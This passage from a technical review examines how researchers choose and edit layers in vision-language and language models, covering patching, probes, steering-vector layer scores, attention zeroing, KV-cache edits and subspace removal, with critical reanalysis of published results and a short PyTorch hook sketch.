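Labelled data may also have influenced the choice of edit strength. The values 5 and 2 scored best of seven settings on labelled MMVP questions, at 63.0% against 61.5% for the unedited model. Four of the six settings that altered the model scored below 61.5%. Using the values 5 and 2 and one fixed layer per model for all benchmarks, Song and Yoo report gains of 1.6 points on TextVQA, 2.6 on GQA and 6.7 on MMVP pairs across four model families. The gain of more than ten points on TextVQA therefore looks specific to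 LLaVA-1.5-7B or to its test conditions.

### Finding where the information is

The sink measures describe a layer's attention in general. Researchers can instead use activation patching or train a probe to look for the layer that holds the information a particular task needs.

In causal tracing, the version of patching that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined for text-only models, the researcher first runs a prompt that the model completes correctly, then adds noise to the words naming its subject. Copying a layer's values from the clean run into the noisy one may bring back the right answer. The layer's score is the fraction of the lost probability that returns:

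effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

In one example, the language model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding noise lowers this to 0.001. A layer that brought it back to 0.46 would have an effect of about one half. Restoring one layer alone has little effect, so researchers usually copy several neighbouring layers at once. The result therefore identifies a region of the network.

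For VLMs, researchers can swap the picture instead of adding noise, as Salazar and colleagues did. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues) uses contrasting pairs of texts to extend the idea to free-form text, where scoring every candidate edit takes a lot of compute. The drawback of patching for raising accuracy is that it works on questions the model answers correctly, since there must be a right answer to restore, whereas the edit has to help on questions the model gets wrong.

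A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations to predict some fact about the input. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations can predict the fact. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of six small VLMs, from the image encoder to the end of the language model. They used a driving simulator to make images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is there or which way a vehicle faces. The simulator supplies the labels, so this method needs no human annotators.

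From the middle of the encoder through to the last decoder layer, the probes could detect whether an object was present. Nearly all the layers pass this test, so it gives little help in choosing one. The probes found no explicit linear code at any layer for the direction an object faced. Theodoridis and colleagues also found cases where the probe succeeded but the model still answered wrongly. They call these cognitive failures, and they call cases where the probe cannot find the information either perceptual failures. Cognitive failures look like the more promising target for a single-layer edit, because the model already contains the information. However, the probe does not show which layer fails to use it, and Theodoridis and colleagues did not test any edits.

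Probe accuracy can also mislead. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares each probe with a control probe trained on a task that has nothing to learn except the distribution of labels. On a task about the colours of objects, probes for six language models ranked the right answer in their top ten 82–88% of the time, but the control probes did so 88–99% of the time. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can score well without finding anything in the activations.

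### Whether the layer that holds the information is the one to edit

Choosing a layer by patching or probing assumes that a layer rich in relevant information is a good one to edit. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, ranks layers by probe accuracy and edits the highest-ranked ones.

Hase and colleagues tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix, to make the model give a false answer. If the assumption held, edits should have worked best at the layers where the tracing effect was largest. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the method's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of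 the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

Most of the variation behind the 94.7% figure is probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, since ROME succeeded at least 96% of the time on average at every other layer tested. That leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task was to force the right answer from a noisy prompt, which is nearly the same as the tracing experiment.

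Their explanation is that tracing finds where the model carries a fact on the way to its answer, while an edit only has to override that fact somewhere. Many layers can do so because they all write to the same residual stream. The experiments changed MLP weights in text-only models, so they do not show that patching is useless for choosing where to zero attention in a VLM. But given these results, anyone who makes that choice from patching alone needs to show that it works.

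More recent work has moved the dispute to probes and steering vectors. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied three models that take text, audio and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions, then added an emotion's direction at one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the model's output. The best layers for the two tasks were far apart:

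| Model | Decoder layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the direction for joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's joy score by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. At layer 18 the rise was 0.15, with a 95% interval that just includes zero; it was 0.19 in a larger sweep. The paper's main figure is a 26-fold gap, but this compares an edit at four layers with an edit at one. Comparing single-layer edits gives a ratio of about seven. Neither ratio means much, because both divide by a rise that is indistinguishable from noise.

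Layer 27 should be a poor choice because it is the last layer, so no later layer can act on the change. Wang and colleagues found that the word for the target emotion jumps to the top of the model's candidate words at layer 23, and they argue that steering works best after the model has formed a representation but before it settles on a word. They turned this into a formula that multiplies probe accuracy above one threshold by the number of layers remaining after another. The formula gave the right layer for Qwen2.5-Omni and was one layer off for Phi-4, but they had fitted both thresholds separately to each model. For MiniCPM, it was nine layers off.

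Wang and colleagues conclude that the best steering layer lies between about half and three quarters of the way through any such model. Three models are thin support for a general rule, especially as their multi-layer edit had no clear effect on MiniCPM. The correlations in the table also count against the strongest reading of the title, because all are positive and none met the preset threshold of 0.30 for dissociation. Layers where the probe did badly tended to be bad for steering too, even though the best probe layer was not the best layer to steer.

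Results from speech models are also mixed. According to *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), probe accuracy had no relation to the benefit of steering in one experiment on the Whisper model (a rank correlation of 0.004), where the best layer was 9 for the probe and 23 for steering. In an experiment on another model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layer was 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a language model at a layer with near-optimal probes changed the activations there, but later layers undid the change within a few steps. The effect reached the output only when the edit covered a range of layers.

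### Scoring layers for a steering vector

Several methods, all developed on text-only models, score layers for steering using the same examples that produce the steering vector. These examples are pairs of inputs, one showing the desired behaviour and one showing its opposite. At each layer, subtracting the second input's activation from the first's gives a displacement δ_i for pair i, and the steering vector v is the average displacement. The scores need no trial edits, but someone has to label which input in each pair shows the behaviour.

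*LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) scores each layer by the sum of its discriminability, D, and its consistency, C. D is high when the two groups of activations lie far apart along v compared with the spread inside each group. C is the average cosine between v and each pair's displacement, which is 1 when all the displacements point the same way. The method applies the vector at the layers with the highest D + C.

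TopoSteer, which Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, introduced, looks at how widely the displacements scatter. After rescaling the activations, it treats each displacement as a point, joins all the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines, and uses the total length as the layer's score. Longer is better, which nearly reverses the idea behind discriminability. If B is the separation between the groups and W the spread within them, stretching that spread by a factor s changes discriminability to

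D = B / (B + s²W)

With B = W = 1, doubling the spread cuts D from 0.5 to 0.2, while the length of the network doubles. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank layers in opposite orders. The proof does not establish which order is better for steering, so this has to be tested experimentally.

They compared the scores on six sets of yes-or-no questions about a model's personality. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the target trait, after steering one layer. In the last column, TopoSteer uses only the displacements' directions, not their lengths.

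| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Discriminability only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

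LayerNavigator and both versions of TopoSteer beat a random layer on every model, but often by very little. The average advantage over the five models is 1.1 percentage points for LayerNavigator, 1.4 for standard TopoSteer and 2.6 for the directions-only version. The 2.6 is mostly because of Qwen-3B. Discriminability alone does worse than a random layer on three of the five models.

Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons when steering one, two or three layers at once. That count uses whichever version of TopoSteer did better in each comparison. The standard version won seven, lost seven and tied one, so the evidence that it is better than LayerNavigator is weak.

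By contrast, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that d′, an index closely related to discriminability, reliably identifies the best layer for steering. The two results come from different experiments, and the usefulness of such a score may depend on the model and the behaviour. It is easy to compare a selector's choice with a random layer, and hard to judge any claim for the selector without that control.

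### A different layer for each input

All these methods choose one layer, or one set of layers, for a whole task. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found in *Where to Steer* that the best layer for steering varies by question. When they picked the best layer for each question knowing the answer, steering had a 55% larger effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and an 86% larger effect in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, than with the best fixed layer.

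To get some of that gain without knowing the answer, they trained a small network to predict the best layer from an embedding of the prompt. They made its training labels by testing every layer on each of about 400 questions per behaviour, or about 12,800 combinations of question and layer in a 32-layer model. Steerability, which measures how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rises as the steering gets stronger, increased from 1.259 to 1.502 for the Llama model and from 1.493 to 1.675 for the Qwen model. These gains of 19% and 12% are over the best fixed layer, a much more demanding comparison than a random layer, but they are well short of what perfect choices would give.

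*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) describes a similar predictor that can rank several layers for each prompt. In its single-layer tests on six personality traits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the target answer an average probability of 77.6% without steering, 81.2% with LayerNavigator's choice of layer and 87.0% with the predictor's. The best fixed layer for each trait gave 85.3%, even though it was chosen using the test answers, which the predictor did not see. On a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, steering at LayerNavigator's layer scored lower than no steering on three of the six traits.

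The predictor's advantage comes from labelled trials. Someone has to steer every layer on hundreds of training questions before the predictor can choose a layer without labels, so the sweep still happens, only earlier. The experiments also score a model on whether it gives a prescribed answer about its personality, which is easier to produce than a correct answer about an unfamiliar picture. Gadgil and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work.

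LayerNavigator and TopoSteer also don't carry over directly to zeroing, because both scores describe a set of displacements and zeroing has no steering direction. Internal measurements could still shorten the list of candidates before a sweep. Cutting 32 layers to five would reduce a sweep with ten labelled questions from 330 answers to 60, and the winning layer would be less likely to have won by chance. But the measurement might discard the best layer. Keeping only the layers nearest the probe's peak would have done so in all three of Wang and colleagues' models.

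## Zeroing, weakening or replacing a layer's output

The simplest way to edit the chosen layer is to zero its attention output. Liu and colleagues also tried overwriting the attention parameters with equal or random values. Another option is to keep the output but make it smaller. These edits all act on the whole output, whatever information it carries.

### Five edits and their formulas

In the table, h_i is the residual stream of token i as it enters the layer, A_i is what self-attention normally adds to it, and u is a vector of ones.

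| Edit | What changes | Stream after the attention step |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | h_i + A_i |
| Zeroing | Every attention parameter becomes 0 | h_i |
| Uniform scaling | Every parameter becomes 1/N | h_i + c_i u |
| Mean replacement | Every parameter becomes the mean of its matrix | h_i + c_i u, with a different c_i |
| Random noise | Every parameter becomes a random number | h_i + a random mixture of the inputs |
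| Weakening | The output shrinks by a factor s between 0 and 1 | h_i + s A_i |

In "uniform scaling", Liu and colleagues overwrite every entry of each attention matrix with 1/N, where N is the matrix's first dimension. The name is misleading, because the edit replaces the entries instead of scaling them. Multiplying a vector by a square matrix filled with 1/N replaces each of the vector's entries with their mean, so each token's value vector becomes one number repeated. Attention averages these numbers over the unmasked tokens, and the layer adds the result, c_i, to every coordinate of the stream.

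In the earlier two-number example, the stream (2, 1) has a mean of 1.5. If the token attends only to itself, uniform scaling adds that mean to both numbers, giving (3.5, 2.5), and "left" still leads by 1, as it does after zeroing. The coordinates of a real model are not answer scores, so a constant shift could have some effect. But c_i averages thousands of positive and negative numbers that largely cancel, so it should usually be small.

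Mean replacement also fills each matrix with a single number. Trained parameters usually include both positive and negative values, so their mean is probably closer to zero than 1/N, which is about 0.0002 for a matrix with 4,096 rows. If so, zeroing, uniform scaling and mean replacement are nearly the same edit and should have similar effects.

Weakening multiplies the layer's output by a factor s between 0 and 1, which keeps its direction and reduces its size. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, define the edit for a chosen set of attention heads, and applying it to every head in a layer weakens the whole attention output. They note that scaling the heads' output is equivalent to multiplying the corresponding weights of the output matrix W_o by s. In the two-number example, attention adds s · (−1, 1), so the stream becomes (2 − s, 1 + s). "Right" has the larger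 number only if s is above 0.5. Setting s to 0.75 therefore keeps the model's answer as "right", while 0.25 changes it to "left", as zeroing does.

### The comparison on LLaVA-Next

Liu and colleagues compared three of the edits on the six tasks of MMStar, using ten probing examples to choose each layer. The table gives the change in accuracy on the test questions, in percentage points.

| Task | Zeroing | Uniform scaling | Mean replacement |
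|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | −2.9 | +2.4 | No layer found |
| Fine-grained perception | +0.9 | −0.4 | −6.2 |
| Instance reasoning | +3.8 | −2.8 | −0.9 |
| Science and technology | +1.0 | −5.2 | −3.4 |
| Logical reasoning | −3.8 | −1.0 | +1.4 |
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +3.8 | +1.0 |
| Reported average | +0.32 | −0.53 | −1.14 |

The last average does not follow from its column. The five changes average −1.62, or −1.35 if the missing task counts as zero.

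The differences between the averages are tiny. Each accuracy behind the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 210, so each task may have had 210 questions. If so, zeroing gained four correct answers over 1,260 questions and uniform scaling lost seven. An edit that randomly switched one answer in ten between right and wrong would change the six-task average with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so neither result would be distinguishable from random switching.

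The baselines also differ between edits, although they should be the same. Subtracting each change from the edited score gives the unedited model's accuracy, which on coarse perception is 66.7% for zeroing and 63.8% for uniform scaling. That 2.9-point gap is about twice the difference between the best and worst averages, and it suggests that the edits were tested on different questions.

A second comparison, on five MMBench tasks, has the same problem. Zeroing gained 0.94 points on average and uniform scaling gained 0.58. On physical property reasoning, zeroing had the larger gain (7.8 points against 5.0) but the lower final score (55.3% against 57.0%), because its baseline was 4.5 points lower.

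Random noise had a much larger effect. In the one example Liu and colleagues show, the edited model answered a geometry question with code fragments and pieces of words in several scripts. They infer that the trained parameters hold knowledge the model needs, even when a layer is a poor fit for the task. But zeroing deletes the same parameters, and the zeroed model still answers the question in fluent English. A likelier explanation is that noise adds a large meaningless vector to every token's stream, which later layers cannot use.

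### Does the layer matter more than the operation?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of layer seems to matter more than the choice of edit. The small averages are compatible with this, but equally with no edit having any real effect on average. The comparison also does not hold the layer fixed, since each edit had its own search, and the results do not identify which layers uniform scaling and mean replacement used.

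Zeroing and uniform scaling changed accuracy in opposite directions on four of the six MMStar tasks. If the two edits are as similar as the algebra suggests, either the searches chose different layers or the test scores are very noisy. Either would be a reason not to rely on a layer chosen with ten examples.

Liu and colleagues applied zeroing and uniform scaling to each layer across six benchmarks and found a strong positive correlation between the resulting accuracies, which they take as further evidence that interfering layers are not an artefact of one edit. However, they correlated the accuracies themselves, not the changes from the unedited model, so differences in difficulty between tasks inflate the correlation. If one task had a baseline of 30% and another 70%, and each edit added independent random error with a standard deviation of three points, the two sets of accuracies would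 still have a correlation of about 0.98. Correlating the changes would remove this effect.

A better test would apply every edit to every layer on the same questions, then measure how much of the variation in the resulting changes comes from the layer and how much from the edit. The answer would depend on which edits the test included. Random noise shows that the choice of edit can matter enormously, but three edits that all fill a matrix with values near zero can hardly differ much.

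An experiment on image features in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) shows a similar pattern. The method compares a model's normal predictions with predictions made without usable image features. Zeroing the features gave a score of 3.55 on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination. Replacing them with a learned "no image" vector gave 3.48, shuffling them gave 3.22, and using Gaussian noise gave 3.15. The method benefits when the second set of predictions contains no visual information, so the same ranking may not hold for edits to a decoder layer. The scores do suggest that zeroing is not an unusually disruptive way to remove information.

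Zeroing is therefore a sensible default among the edits that remove a layer's contribution, mainly because it is the simplest. The strength s may matter more than the choice among the three constant fills, since Hegde and colleagues found that partial weakening raised yes/no accuracy more than zeroing did on the VLM VILA-U.

### Why the edits leave the MLP alone

When Liu and colleagues zeroed the MLP of an early layer or the last layer, accuracy on MMStar fell by up to 48 points on coarse perception, 46 on instance reasoning, 38 on logical reasoning, 37 on fine-grained perception, 26 on mathematics and 22 on science and technology.

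The unedited model answers about 30% of the mathematics questions correctly, so a drop of 26 points leaves about 4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The edited model had evidently stopped producing usable answers to most questions.

Restricting TaLo to attention was reasonable, since zeroing the MLP in the middle layers brought no significant gain. But the contrast with the main attention results is partly due to test size. Two extra correct answers add 6.7 points in an MMMU subject but only 0.8 in an MMStar task, so chance gains are much easier to find in the MMMU sweep. A fair comparison would test attention and the MLP on the same questions.

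The experiment also tests only complete removal. A milder edit of the MLP might still help, since trimming MLP matrices has improved text-only models.

### Editing a second layer

Liu and colleagues used ten probing examples to look for a second layer to zero alongside the one TaLo selected. The table gives the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The one-layer results come from the comparison of edits above.

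| Task | First layer | Second layer | Change with one layer | Change in the two-layer experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | 1 | 6 | −2.9 | −3.8 |
| Fine-grained perception | 15 | 29 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Instance reasoning | 11 | None found | +3.8 | +1.0 |
| Science and technology | 31 | None found | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 8 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| Mathematics | 6 | 13 | +2.9 | −3.8 |

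Three of the six entries in the single-layer row of the original two-layer results table do not match the earlier comparison. The row lists 38.6% (−3.8) for science and technology, against 32.9% (+1.0) earlier; 31.0% (−2.9) for logical reasoning, against 38.6% (−3.8); and 32.9% (+2.5) for mathematics, against 31.0% (+2.9). The scores appear to have moved into the wrong columns, and the gain of 2.9 has become a loss. A reader comparing scores in the science column would wrongly conclude that the two-layer experiment turned a loss of 3.8 points into a small gain.

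Whenever the search found a second layer, zeroing both layers lowered the score below that of the unedited model. That fits Liu and colleagues' view that interfering layers are rare, but ten examples may be too few to identify a second one. In mathematics, layer 13 must have looked promising on the probing set, yet also zeroing it turned a gain of 2.9 points on the test questions into a loss of 3.8. The search also never tried a pair that excluded the best single layer, so it could have missed two layers that help only when both are zeroed.

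Instance reasoning happens to provide a check on the noise. The search found no second layer for this task, so the edit should have been the same in both experiments, but the gain was 3.8 points in one and 1.0 in the other. That 2.8-point difference is as large as most of the effects in the table.

### Making the edit with a removable hook

A hook can zero or weaken a layer's output without touching the stored weights. The following sketch follows the conventions of PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks:

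```python
s = 0.0          # 0 removes the output; 1 leaves it unchanged
when = "both"    # "prompt", "generation" or "both"

def edit(module, inputs, output):
    attention, *rest = output
    reading_prompt = attention.shape[1] > 1
    if when == "both" or (when == "prompt") == reading_prompt:
        attention = s * attention
    return (attention, *rest)

handle = decoder.layers[k].self_attn.register_forward_hook(edit)
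answer = model.generate(image, question)
handle.remove()
```

The library calls `edit` each time layer k (counting from 0) finishes its attention step, and the later parts of the model receive the altered output. The model normally processes all the prompt's tokens together and then generates one token at a time, so the number of tokens shows which phase is running. Because the hook acts after the output matrix, setting s to 0 also removes any bias that the matrix adds.

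The last line removes the hook, which restores normal behaviour for new questions. But if the program reuses intermediate results saved from an edited prompt, the edit will still affect the answers.

### Editing while the model reads or while it answers

While reading the prompt, the model stores each layer's keys and values in the key-value (KV) cache so that later tokens can attend to them without the model recomputing them. The same pass also produces the scores for the first token of the answer.

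An edit that begins after the prompt pass usually can't change the answer to a yes/no question, because that pass already produces the first token's scores. Suppose the question is "Is there a dog?" and the prompt pass gives "Yes" a score of 3.1 and "No" a score of 2.4. A model that picks the highest score answers "Yes", and a later edit can change only the words that follow. To change the answer, the edit has to act during the prompt pass, or the model has to recompute the first token's scores afterwards. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a later edit can still change the answer, because the deciding word comes after the reasoning.

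A user describes this problem in *LLaVA Steering*, a discussion on the Hugging Face forum. Their method increased LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to the image whenever it fell too low during generation. This reduced false objects in captions but failed to correct wrong yes/no answers on POPE, though the user gives no scores. Timing may not be the only cause, since more attention to a picture without a dog does not necessarily give the model a clear signal that the dog is absent. One reply suggests applying the edit before the first answer token and checking whether the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" changes.

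An edit made only while the model reads the prompt can still affect later tokens through the key-value cache. Zeroing attention in one layer changes the keys and values of the layers above, but not that layer's own, which the model computes from the layer's input. The last layer has no layers above it, so a prompt-only edit there directly affects only the first answer token.

Researchers can also edit the cache. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) change the stored keys and values of one prompt token at every layer, once, before generation. They add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt and process it after the edit, so that the changed cache can influence the first word of the answer. They argue that a single edit is more stable than repeated ones, whose effects can build up across layers and tokens.

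*Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to VLMs. Its method, PTI, adjusts the cached keys and values of the image tokens and the last text token at all layers. PTI uses differences between images that show only an object and images that show only its background, and a similar contrast for text. The table compares it with VTI and VISTA, two methods that keep intervening during generation. A lower CHAIR_s means fewer captions mention objects that are not in the image. POPE accuracy is an average over three sets of questions.

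| Model and test | Unedited | VTI | VISTA | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_s | 47.4 | 35.4 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, CHAIR_s | 39.6 | 29.2 | 39.0 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat, CHAIR_s | 25.8 | 24.0 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE accuracy | 79.9 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, POPE accuracy | 83.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat, POPE accuracy | 83.9 | 84.8 | 85.9 | 85.1 |

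Zhang and colleagues attribute part of PTI's advantage to timing. They think edits during generation often come too late, because a model that has already named an object that isn't in the image makes further errors based on it. PTI also adds at most 2% to the time per token, compared with 6–8% for VTI and 34–64% for VISTA.

These results do not isolate the effect of timing, because PTI also differs from the other methods in what it edits and in how it treats image and text tokens. The choice of tokens alone had a large effect. On LLaVA-1.5, applying the image edit to every image token reduced CHAIR_s from 47.4 to 16.8, while applying it only at the last token reduced it to 41.2. PTI also lowered the captions' F1 score from 75.3 to 72.7, and stronger settings made the captions much shorter. A clean test of timing would compare the same edit in the same layer when applied only during prompt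 processing, only during generation, and during both.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, separate the two phases more directly, though in text-only models. They fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks, then had each original model generate from its fine-tuned version's cache, and the reverse. Habits such as answering in German mostly transferred with the prompt's cache. Skills such as extracting data into a structured format generally did not, even when the original model also used the fine-tuned cache for the answer tokens. For some traits, including giving harmful advice, adding the last prompt token to the transferred cache made a substantial difference.

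The fine-tuning changed every layer, so the findings may not carry over to a single-layer edit, but they suggest that the best time to apply an edit depends on the task. An edit applied only while the model processes the prompt may be enough to change a general tendency in the answers, while an edit to a skill may have to stay active as the model generates its answer.

Even during generation, the edit may be more useful for some words than for others. *Steer Where It Matters* reports that the image influences only some of the tokens a VLM generates, so an edit of constant strength is too strong at some steps or too weak at others. Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also propose an attention edit that depends on the context in *See Only When Needed*. TaLo, by contrast, keeps the chosen layer's attention at zero for the whole prompt and every word of the answer.

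## Removing or adding a direction inside a layer

Zeroing a layer's attention discards everything that attention would have added to the residual stream, useful or not. A narrower edit changes each token's vector along one or a few directions and leaves the other directions unchanged. Subspace removal deletes the vector's components along the chosen directions, while adding a steering vector moves the activation further along one direction. In both cases the researcher has to find the right direction as well as the right layer.

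### The two formulas

For subspace removal, put k directions into a matrix U as its columns. Each has length 1, and they are all at right angles to one another. The product Uᵀh measures how far the activation h extends along each direction. Multiplying by U turns those measurements back into a vector, which the edit subtracts:

h' = h − UUᵀh

If a layer's activation is h = (4, 2) and the direction to remove is u = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along u has length 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The edit subtracts 4u = (2.4, 3.2) and leaves (1.6, −1.2), which has no component along u.

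Zero can be an unusual value, though. If the average activation μ also extends some way along u, the edit removes that shared part together with whatever is particular to the input. A version with a centring term removes only the departure from the average:

h' = h − UUᵀ(h − μ)

If the average μ is (2, 1), it extends 2 along u, so the centred edit subtracts 2u instead of 4u. The result is (2.8, 0.4), which also extends 2 along u.

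By comparison, adding a steering vector (h' = h + αv) with v = (−1, 1) and α = 1.5 moves the same h to (2.5, 3.5). Steering adds the same vector to every steered token, whereas removal changes each token in proportion to its component along u and leaves a token with no such component unchanged.

Removing or adding a direction usually edits the residual stream as it leaves a layer. This changes the sum of the input embeddings and all layer outputs so far, whereas zeroing a layer's output affects only that layer's contribution. Later layers can add a removed direction back.

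### Finding the directions that carry text

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, used subspace removal to find the layers through which writing in a picture, such as a shop sign, reaches the answer. The ability to read such writing is optical character recognition (OCR). They started from EgoTextVQA, a collection of first-person photographs that contain signs, labels and screens. For each photograph they made a copy with the text painted over, ran both versions through the VLM, and subtracted one layer's activations from the other's:

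Δh = h_original − h_inpainted

They did this for 315 pairs, which gave a set of difference vectors at each layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These principal components become the columns of U. A hook removes the first few from a layer's output, for both image and text tokens, while the model reads the prompt and while it answers. The edit has no centring term.

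At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, the first component accounted for 72.9% of the variance in the differences. This is a share of the change that text makes, not of the whole activation. When Steinberg and Gal instead painted over random boxes without text, the first component accounted for only 12.3%. Removing the directions learned from these boxes lowered OCR accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 69.6 points for the directions learned from text, so the text directions reflect the text rather than the painting-over.

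PCA can miss an effect that is the same in every picture, because it normally subtracts the average difference before measuring spread. Suppose three pairs gave the differences (3, −1), (3, 0) and (3, 1). Text always adds 3 to the first number, but only the second varies, so the first component would be (0, 1) and removing it would leave the constant effect in place. The large losses in OCR accuracy show that the real components captured much of what the model uses for reading, but those components may not be the whole text signal.

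### What removing the text directions did

To locate the relevant layers, Steinberg and Gal removed the components at each layer in turn and measured OCR accuracy on separate photographs. In Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy fell most at layers 16 to 20 of 36. They then ran the edited model on three benchmarks, chosen because their questions require looking but not reading: CountBench, RealWorldQA, and EmbSpatial, which asks about spatial relations that a robot would need to understand. The table shows the results of removing five components.

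| Layers edited | Loss of OCR accuracy (points) | CountBench | EmbSpatial | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.4 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| 16 | 13.4 | 94.1 | 81.0 | 71.0 |
| 17 | 53.6 | 96.2 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| 18 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 62.0 |
| 19 | 27.3 | 96.2 | 80.5 | 72.0 |
| 20 | 29.9 | 91.4 | 79.5 | 69.0 |
| 17, 18 and 19 | 56.2 | 95.7 | 79.5 | 76.0 |

At layer 16, the edit raised CountBench from 91.4 to 94.1 and lowered RealWorldQA from 75.0 to 71.0. Every single-layer edit in the table lowered RealWorldQA. Some of its street scenes probably include signs, so part of the drop may come from the model reading text less well. Steinberg and Gal prefer the edit that covers layers 17–19, which raised counting by 4.3 points and RealWorldQA by one but lowered EmbSpatial by two. The largest gain on counting, 6.9 points, came from removing three components at all five layers from 16 to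 20.

These differences amount to only a few answers. The CountBench scores in the table match whole numbers of correct answers out of 186, so the layer-16 gain would be five questions. The RealWorldQA scores for this model are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of 100 questions, although the paper describes its evaluations as using complete datasets. On a test of that size, the one-point gain from the preferred edit would be one question. Steinberg and Gal also picked the best edit from more than a dozen by its score on these same benchmarks.

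The paper gives the counting results twice, and some of the numbers differ. The layer-16 gain is 2.7 points in the first version and 4.8 in the second, and the layer-19 gain is 4.8 points in the first and 0.2 in the second. Removing three components at layer 17 gains 2.7 points in the first version and loses 0.4 in the second. The multi-layer edits gain 4.3 and 6.9 points in both versions.

Steinberg and Gal suggest that removing text processing helps the model count because text competes with other visual information for room in the stream. If so, counting should improve most where the edit harms reading most, but the results don't follow that pattern. The layer-18 edit lowered OCR accuracy by 72.7 points and improved counting by half a point, while the layer-16 edit lowered OCR accuracy by only 13.4 points and improved counting by several. Removing only the first component at layers 16–20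 lowered OCR accuracy the most, by 86.1 points, and made counting slightly worse. Because the edit is uncentred, it also changes activations for pictures without text, so some of its effects may be unrelated to text.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence for the link between text and counting. For each of the model's 720 attention heads, Steinberg and Gal divided its attention to text regions by its attention to the background. They then switched off the 93 heads with the highest ratios. OCR accuracy fell by 8.2 points and CountBench rose by 5.0. As a control, they switched off ten random sets of 93 heads, which lowered CountBench by 6.8 points on average and OCR accuracy by 2.1. The improvement in counting therefore depended on switching off text-selective heads, not just any 93 heads.

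The position of the heads may explain the difference between the text-selective and random sets. The text-selective heads cluster in layers 17–24, while the random sets presumably include heads from the early layers, where removing attention tends to do the most harm. Random sets drawn from the same layers would be a fairer control. Steinberg and Gal also don't report counting results for random directions, the control needed for the subspace edit itself.

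### The depth at which text matters in each model

Steinberg and Gal ran the same search on five models from three families. The last three columns give the largest drop in accuracy, in points, on each set of reading questions, along with the layer that produced it. OCRBench covers many kinds of printed and artistic text, and InfoVQA asks about infographics. They took the directions from EgoTextVQA in every case.

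| Model (decoder layers) | Main layers for reading | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B (28) | 8–10 and 25–26 | 62.4 (layer 26) | 20.0 (layer 26) | 72.0 (layer 26) |
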